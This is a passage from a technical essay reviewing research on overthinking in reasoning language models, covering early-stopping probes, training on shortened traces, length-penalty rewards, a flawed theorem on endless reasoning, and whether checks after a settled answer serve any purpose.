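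A probe avoids this extra computation because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* trains a linear probe to predict, at the end of each sentence, whether the current forced answer matches the eventual final answer. The model stops reasoning when the probe's score passes a threshold, which a developer can raise to protect accuracy or lower to save more tokens. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, the probe saved Qwen3-4B about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than two points. Saving 1,000 tokens on numeric questions reduced accuracy by about four points.

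One probe trained on all the tasks did about as well as separate probes for each task, so a developer might not need a new one for every use. However, the researchers compared the probes only with a rule that stopped at random, which is easy to beat. They also didn't test very long traces, where a model has more time to revise an answer that looked final.

Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect the commitment boundary, the point where confidence rises most, and say that stopping there saves up to 55 percent of the trace with negligible loss. The 55 percent is the median saving for the most favourable combinations of model and benchmark in a test of how well the probes locate the boundary. In one of these combinations, Gemma 4 on MATH-500, the probe fired too early in 16 percent of traces.

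Their accuracy tests show smaller savings and larger losses. On MATH-500, stopping at the first sign of a final answer saved 39 percent of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 80 percent to about 71 percent. Waiting for five consecutive signs saved 26 percent and lowered accuracy only to about 78 percent. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6 percent of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent.

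These probes still did better than cutting every trace at the same percentage of its length, so they detect something about individual traces. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the models could answer with no reasoning, which may have made the task harder, since those questions are presumably the safest to stop early. They warn against this kind of early stopping where a single wrong answer could have serious consequences, as in medicine or law.

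### Training on the first correct solution

Training can use hindsight, which a stopping rule can't. Researchers know the reference answers to training problems, so they can cut a finished response at exactly the right place and train the model to write more like the shortened version.

Chen and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview. They used the model's own correct responses to each training problem to train it to prefer a short response over the longest one. They compared several ways of making the short response.

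| Preferred response in training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Shortest complete response | 92.4% | 1,872 |
| Cut after the first correct solution | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| Cut after one further correct solution | 92.8% | 1,331 |
| Only solutions that add a new strategy | 91.8% | 1,286 |

Training on the first correct solution alone removed more than half the tokens and lowered the score by two points. Keeping one confirming solution as well recovered almost all of the loss and added about 300 tokens. The result is consistent with the researchers' concern that, without the second solution, the model would revert to behaving like a conventional one. A model trained without examples of checking may stop checking even when its first answer is wrong.

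However, the evidence for this is thin. The gap between 91.0 and 92.8 percent is nine problems out of 500, and the version trained on new strategies solved five fewer problems than the one trained with a confirming solution, at nearly the same length. On other benchmarks, the model trained with a confirming solution gained 1.2 points on GSM8K, lost half a point on GPQA and solved one fewer problem on AIME 2024. Many developers would accept that loss on AIME for using 46 percent fewer tokens, but 30 problems are too few to rule out a larger loss.

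Where the cut falls seems to matter. Min and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill-7B on traces cut at PUMA's stopping points, and its average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 63.0 to 66.9 percent while it used 19 percent fewer tokens. When they chose the cuts from points at fixed intervals instead, accuracy fell to 54.1 percent. AIME 2024 again counts for a third of the average, but the second model was also worse on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

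### What a concise model gives up

*Concise-9B* keeps its training traces whole. In each of two rounds, the current model attempted each of about 3,000 problems four times, and the next version trained on the two shortest correct attempts at each problem. A small share of the training text came from a separate exercise where the model received its four attempts and derived the answer again.

On 8,983 new problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the resulting model scored 82.0 percent, against 82.2 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, and used 34 percent fewer tokens. No stopping rule in the paper comes close to this result. On the hard set, stopping after three matching answers would have saved more tokens but lowered the score by 9.2 points, while the concise model solved only four fewer of the 1,276 problems.

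Although 86 percent of the saving in reasoning tokens came from after the settling point, the reasoning before that point also shrank, by 12 percent. To test whether the concise model had just learned to give up sooner, the paper checks what Qwen3.5-9B would have answered on each hard problem if stopped at the same length as the concise model. Qwen3.5-9B would have been right on 866 problems, and the concise model was right on 930. Part of the gap arises because a model does better when it finishes naturally than when it is interrupted. After an adjustment for this, the concise model was still ahead by about 45 problems, so it had learned to reach some answers sooner.

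When both models could continue their unfinished traces to 80,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B solved 32 more of the hard problems and the concise model only 11 more, which left the concise model 25 behind. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1 to 49 problems, but 15 of the 25 were in competition mathematics, where long reasoning is most likely to help. This loss did not show at the lower token limit, which cut off Qwen3.5-9B before its extra reasoning could succeed.

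So the model can lose correct answers even when most of the tokens saved come from after the settling point. The training made it more likely to stop early on every problem, including the few it would have solved with longer reasoning. Choosing the shortest correct attempts may strengthen this effect, because problems that the model can solve only with very long reasoning seldom produce short examples. In this case, no example was longer than 8,000 tokens, the limit for attempts during training.

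The saving also depends on how long the original model's traces are. The same recipe reduced the tokens used by Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model from another developer, by only 1 to 4 percent. Its traces were already much shorter than Qwen3.5-9B's, so there was less to remove by training it on its shortest correct attempts.

### Penalising what follows the answer

Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, put the location of the answer directly into the reward. Their work, done largely at Amazon, first fine-tunes a model on shorter responses and then applies reinforcement learning. For a response $y$ with length $L(y)$, let $y_{\text{first}}$ be the part up to the first written correct answer. The reward is

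$$R(y) = R_C(y) - \lambda\,\frac{L(y) - L(y_{\text{first}})}{L(y)}$$

if the final answer is correct, and $R_C(y)$ alone if it isn't. $R_C$ rewards a correct answer in the right format, and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. In the invented trace, 300 of the 1,000 tokens follow the answer, so the penalty is 0.3.

A model isn't penalized for correcting a wrong first answer, because the first correct answer appears only with the correction. The aim is to discourage checks of correct answers while still allowing wrong ones to be fixed. But the model has to choose whether to check an answer before establishing whether it is correct.

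Suppose the model is 90 percent sure of an answer, and a correct response gets a reward of 1. A check would take up 30 percent of the trace and repair half of all wrong answers without spoiling any correct ones. Stopping at once gives an average reward of 0.9. Checking gives 0.9 × 0.7 for answers that were already correct and 0.1 × 0.5 for repaired ones, a total of 0.68. The reward therefore favours stopping, although the check would raise accuracy from 90 to 95 percent. With these numbers, checking gives a higher reward only if the model is less than 62.5 percent sure. A smaller $\lambda$ would make checks worthwhile more often.

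We should therefore expect some loss of accuracy, and Rakotonirina and colleagues found a loss for most of their models. Across seven benchmarks that included code and long documents, one version of the method shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 28 percent and lowered its average accuracy from 69.9 to 68.7 percent. It shortened Qwen3-32B's responses by 40 percent and lowered its accuracy from 74.8 to 72.2 percent. Responses from a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 became 26 percent shorter and slightly more accurate.

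The penalty also has a loophole, because it depends on the share of tokens that come after the answer. If the model in the invented trace wrote another 2,000 tokens before its answer, the penalty would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. The model could also avoid the penalty entirely by doing its checking before it wrote the answer down. Training evidently didn't push the models far in this direction, since their responses became shorter overall. On AIME, their responses were more accurate and used fewer tokens than the original model's responses cut in hindsight at the first correct answer. As with *Concise-9B*, training had shortened the reasoning before the answer too.

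### Whether ignoring length makes endless reasoning optimal

A penalty on length seems essential if Zhai and colleagues are right that a reward for correctness alone makes overthinking optimal. Their theorem uses a simple model of reasoning in which a problem requires $K$ successful advances. At each step, the reasoner tries to advance, idles or stops. Each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Idling, which represents rechecks and restatements, makes no progress. The reward is 1 if the reasoner has at least $K$ successes when it stops and 0 otherwise. According to the theorem, no policy (a rule for choosing the next action) with finite expected length is optimal.

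The proof takes any policy of finite expected length and calls the number of attempts it makes $M$. It treats the successes among those attempts as binomial, like heads in $M$ tosses of a coin, so that all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^M$. This gives

$$P(\text{failure}) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^M\right] > 0$$

The proof then describes a better policy, which makes the same choices but keeps trying to advance whenever the original would stop with fewer than $K$ successes. This policy eventually succeeds with probability 1, so the original wasn't optimal.

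The binomial step fails if the reasoner's actions can depend on its progress. A policy that attempts to advance until it has $K$ successes and then stops always earns the full reward. Each success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the expected length is $K/p$ attempts plus one step to stop. With $K = 3$ and $p = 0.5$, that is seven steps. The policy is optimal and its expected length is finite, so the theorem as stated is false.

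The error is that $M$ now depends on how the attempts turned out. If $K = 1$ and the reasoner stopped after five attempts, it must have failed four times and then succeeded. The probability that all five failed is zero, not $(1-p)^5$.

The paper's definitions allow this policy, because each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. The proof's own improved policy needs the same information, since its actions depend on whether it has reached $K$ successes. If it stops when it reaches them, its expected length is at most $K/p$ steps more than the original's, so it is also a counterexample.

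For the theorem to hold, Zhai and colleagues would have to assume that the reasoner can't tell which attempts have succeeded. The number of attempts then can't depend on their results, and any finite number leaves some chance of failure. With $K = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, ten attempts all fail 1 time in 1,024, and an eleventh halves that risk. But the only optimal policy would then never stop, so it would never give an answer.

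Real models are somewhere in between, with an imperfect sense of whether they are right. Something like the theorem would hold for them if every further check supplied new evidence and did no harm, because a model could then always gain a little by continuing. But many checks repeat an earlier method, and further reasoning sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. That can't happen in the paper's model, where successes are never lost. Even where both conditions hold, the gains soon become too small to affect training. A fall in the failure rate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2,048 would hardly ever show up among the 16 outputs per question that DeepSeek compared.

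A weaker claim needs none of these assumptions. If the reward ignores length, a policy that stops at $K$ successes gets the same reward as one that takes another 1,000 useless steps before stopping. Such a reward doesn't require overthinking, but a habit of useless rechecking can survive training under it. This is a good reason to try a length penalty, but it doesn't support the paper's further conclusion that only a change in training can fix the problem. PUMA removes about a quarter of the tokens without changing the model, with a small loss of accuracy.

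## Whether an early answer shows that the later tokens do nothing

If a model can already give its final answer 40 percent of the way through a trace, it is tempting to conclude that the remaining 60 percent does nothing. Written out, the argument is:

1. When an experimenter cuts the trace after step k, the model gives its final answer.
2. So the first k steps are sufficient for that answer.
3. So the later tokens make no difference to the answer.
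4. So the later tokens have no function.

Only the first line is a measurement. Scalena and colleagues infer from it that the text up to the commitment boundary is sufficient to reproduce the answer. They also write that the steps after the boundary "seem to have no causal influence on the model's final answer", but they caution against treating the later tokens as "fully functionally useless".

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* concludes that much of the reasoning is "unnecessary for correctness and can be safely eliminated" because the tokens involved "do not change the predicted answer under forced completion".

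Zhai and colleagues define their ratio more carefully. They say it measures "informational redundancy" (steps that are no longer needed), not "computational redundancy" (steps the model produced in vain). However, the paper later treats its high ratios as evidence of overthinking, which implies that the steps were wasted.

### What the cue adds

A forced answer depends on both the prefix and the cue. The cue contains no information about the problem, so the model must get that information from the question, the prefix or its own parameters. But the cue does make the model answer when it would otherwise have kept working, which is why Scalena and colleagues call their cue a "soft intervention".

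Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, measured how much the wording of the cue matters. They used two cues to force answers from the same prefixes, taken from 652 finished traces by Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-7B on mathematics problems. The two cues produced different answers 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16 percent of the time in the final third. They were about equally accurate, differing by less than one percentage point over all 46,360 pairs of answers.

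Some of these disagreements probably come from formatting, because 16 percent is high for traces that are nearly finished. But formatting problems would have to be far more common early in a trace to explain the 54 percent. Mo and colleagues conclude that an early forced answer is often a placeholder that the model produces only in response to the cue.

Some early answers may still be credible, because the 54 percent covers all early prefixes, including many whose forced answer later changed. The two cues would presumably agree more often where the forced answer already matches the final one. An experimenter could test this by counting a prefix as sufficient only if both cues produce the final answer.

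Even when a forced answer is reliable, the model may have to finish the work without writing it down. In the invented trace, the answer settles at step 4, when the model has listed the divisors of 56 but has not yet subtracted 7 from them, dropped the two small bases or added the other two. Steps 5 to 7 come after this point and contain the only complete derivation of 70 before the model starts to recheck it. A person who wants to follow the solution needs those steps, even though the model can answer without them.

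### Text that could have changed the answer

If the prefix and the cue are sufficient, forced answers can show that the later tokens the model wrote didn't change its answer. Different tokens might still have changed it.

By definition, the actual tokens after the settling point don't change the answer. If a model corrects its answer in the second-to-last sentence of a trace, the settling point moves to that sentence. Every trace therefore has a stable answer after its settling point, however willing the model is to revise its answers, so that stability isn't evidence that the model had stopped considering alternatives.

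If k is instead the first cut where the forced answer matches the final one, the later tokens may well change the answer, as step 3 does in the invented trace.

An answer that looks settled partway through a trace can still change. Mo and colleagues forced an answer every 64 tokens in 1,500 traces by R1-Distill-7B on MATH-500. In 736 traces, successive forced answers agreed on an answer that the model later abandoned, and 84 percent of those traces still ended correctly. On one problem, ten forced answers in a row were 37 before the model reached the correct answer, 46.

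They also examined a rule that stops a trace after 12 matching answers. In 216 cases, or 10.6 percent of its stops, the model would have abandoned the answer if it had continued. The rule cut off a correction in 155 of these cases and saved a correct answer that the model would have lost in only 16. In the other 45, the model would have replaced one wrong answer with another. A long run of matching answers is therefore good evidence that the answer will last, but when the answer changes, it usually changes from wrong to right.

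### Corrupting the numbers

Scalena and colleagues tested whether changing the later text affects the answer. They adapted a method from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), which changes reasoning steps to see whether the answer depends on them. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, they picked a fixed percentage of the numbers at random and raised or lowered each by 1 to 5. They then forced the model to answer and compared its answer with the one from the original full trace.

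In one condition, they kept the whole trace and altered only the numbers after the commitment boundary. In the other, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered the numbers in that text. They don't report the condition in the last row of the table.

| Text up to the boundary | Text after the boundary | Same answer with 20% of numbers altered | Same answer with 50% of numbers altered |
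|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Altered | 95% | 72% |
| Altered | Removed | 61% | 27% |
| Altered | Intact | – | – |

When no numbers were altered, the model reproduced the original answer from the text up to the boundary in every trace that was kept. The large gap between the first two rows is reasonable evidence that the answer depends more on the earlier text.

But when half of the later numbers were altered, the answer changed in 28 percent of runs, even though the prefix was intact and sufficient on its own. If the later text could not affect the answer, this figure should have been close to zero. The model evidently uses that text when it answers, and enough errors in it can override an intact prefix.

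The 28 percent doesn't show that the original text was useful. Models sometimes copy an answer from the text, so altering the numbers may have misled gpt-oss-20b simply because some of them restated the answer. Suppose the later text states the answer twice, and the model goes wrong only when both statements are changed. The answer would then change in 4 percent of runs with 20 percent of the numbers altered (0.2²), and in 25 percent with half altered (0.5²). The observed figures are 5 and 28 percent. Other explanations could fit two data points equally well, but this one shows how text that merely repeats an answer can still affect the model's final answer.

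The two conditions also differ in how much unaltered text remains. When the later numbers are wrong, the model still has the original earlier reasoning, but when the earlier numbers are wrong, it has no unaltered text because the rest of the trace is deleted. If a trace derived the answer twice, equally well on each side of the boundary, altering the second derivation would do little harm because the first would be intact, while altering the first and deleting the second would do a lot. The results would look much like those in the table, although neither derivation mattered more than the other.

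The condition in the last row would help settle this. If the answer often survived errors in the prefix as long as the later text was intact, the later text would be serving as a backup.

Even that test wouldn't let the model write anything new. The later checks would still refer to the original numbers, so the model couldn't notice an error and correct it. To find out whether its checks respond to mistakes, an experimenter would have to plant an error before the boundary and let the model continue from there.

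The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one model and one 30-problem contest. Scalena and colleagues call methods that alter the text "inherently noisy", because the results depend on how the model interprets the altered version. They therefore mainly cut traces instead.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* finds that steps with a causal influence on the answer are often interleaved with "decorative" steps that have very little, which is a further reason to doubt that a single boundary separates useful text from useless text. The paper acknowledges that its method may miss some causal pathways, so a step that seems decorative may still affect the answer.

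### Checks that change nothing

Later tokens that make no difference in one trace can still be part of a habit that is useful across many. Suppose a model solves 1,000 problems and checks its first answer to each:

| First answer | Answer after the check | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 895 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

The checks raise the number of correct answers from 900 to 945. In 895 of the 945 traces that end correctly, or 95 percent, the check does not change the answer. Deleting any one of those 895 checks would do no harm, but deleting all 1,000 checks would lower accuracy from 94.5 to 90 percent.

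The 95 percent mostly reflects how often the first answer was right. A checker that corrected all 100 wrong answers and spoiled none would still leave the answer unchanged in 900 of the 1,000 traces, while a useless checker that always confirmed the first answer would leave it unchanged in all 1,000. The more often a model's first answer is right, the harder it is to tell these two checkers apart by counting unchanged answers.

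The benefit depends on the repairs and the losses. If $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the checks repair and $s$ the share of right answers that they spoil, the gain in accuracy is

$$G = (1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × (5/900) = 0.045.

These numbers are more realistic for some problems than for others. On AIME 2025, Kang and colleagues found that checks removed at most a tenth of the errors on balance. At that rate, the gain would be one point instead of 4.5.

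Checks can also help without being worth the tokens they use. If each check takes 1,000 tokens, the model in the example uses about 22,000 tokens for every additional correct answer. If the gain were one percentage point, it would use 100,000. A developer might reasonably accept this for a medical calculation but not for a trivia game.

People check their work for similar reasons. An accountant who adds a column of figures twice and gets the same total changes nothing in the books, but the second addition was still worthwhile because the accountant couldn't have known that the totals would match.

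In *Why Double-Check?*, the philosopher Woodard defends the stronger view that people can rationally check something they already know. In one example, a student called Riley solves an equation in an exam and comes to know that x = 15. Riley later puts 15 back into the equation, which doesn't change the answer but makes Riley more confident of it. Checking can also make people less likely to abandon a belief when they meet new evidence, or guard against errors that the first method might have missed.

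Whitcomb, whom Woodard quotes, disagrees and thinks that continuing to inquire after gaining knowledge is "like continuing to eat after being nourished". But this dispute is about people who already know the answer, so it gives no reason to object to a check when one first answer in ten is wrong, as in the example. Woodard also accepts that checking again eventually becomes irrational, and producing 13 solutions to 2 + 3 is surely past that point.

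People can appear to check something without trying to learn more about it. Woodard describes Eliza, who is certain that she has bought cinema tickets and looks up the confirmation only to reassure a friend. *Checking Again* distinguishes people who are trying to collect more information from those who jiggle a lock extra times out of habit. The later part of a trace could resemble a real check or a habit of this kind. Either would leave a right answer unchanged, but only a real check is likely to change a wrong one.

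The wording of a trace doesn't show whether the model is still revising its answer or has already settled on one. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences that begin with words such as "wait", "but" and "check", and found them about equally common before and after the commitment boundary.

### Effects on confidence

Later tokens can also change a model's stated confidence while its answer stays the same. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how well stated confidence matches accuracy. In one trace, a 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point where the researchers interrupted it and made it answer. Its stated confidence rose when the trace added a supporting fact, fell when it introduced Pericles as an alternative, and rose again when it ruled him out.

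They then had GPT-4.1 edit the model's traces to remove the alternatives and changes of direction, leaving only the reasoning that led directly to the final answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy hardly changed, from 72.7 to 73.1 percent. But the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, rose from 4.2 to 16.1 percentage points. With no reasoning at all, it was 15.0 points. A second set of questions gave a similar result.

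This is strong evidence that text can matter even when it has almost no effect on accuracy. It is less direct evidence on the text after an answer, because the edits could remove material from anywhere in a trace. Yoon and colleagues also cut traces at every tenth of their length, which tests the question here more directly. As the traces got longer, the reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate, while their answers improved only slightly.

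More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's confidence estimates, though. Yoon and colleagues found that forcing a model to continue by adding "Wait" at the end of its reasoning did not reliably help. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at judging how confident experts were in scientific claims. On claims from the United Nations climate panel, the model overstated the confidence level by 6 points with no reasoning and by 21.3 points with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens.

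The two tasks differ because the Gemini model was estimating the experts' confidence, not the chance that its own answer was right. But the results together show that extra reasoning can make confidence estimates better or worse, and a forced answer may not reveal either effect. Scalena and colleagues mention other possible effects that their method can't detect. For example, the later tokens might help the model with the user's next question, or matter more when the model samples its answer instead of always choosing the most probable token.

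### What the argument does establish

If a model gives its final answer when forced to answer after step k and at every later cut, then the prefix up to step k and the cue were enough to produce that answer. Someone who had known to stop there could have saved the later tokens on that problem and received the same answer.

The number of tokens after the settling point is therefore a reasonable estimate of the most an ideal stopping rule could save without changing any answers. *Concise-9B* calls these tokens "slack" in much this sense. To show that the tokens have no function, researchers would need to remove the same kind of text from every trace, including those where the first answer was wrong, and find no loss in accuracy or in anything else the user needs. The practical methods for stopping early usually lost some accuracy.

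An early answer also rules out some explanations of how the model reached it. If an argument for 70 first appears in a trace after the forced answer has settled on 70, writing that argument can't be what first enabled the model to answer 70. The model may still have done the same calculation earlier without writing it down, and writing it out later may have kept the answer from changing.
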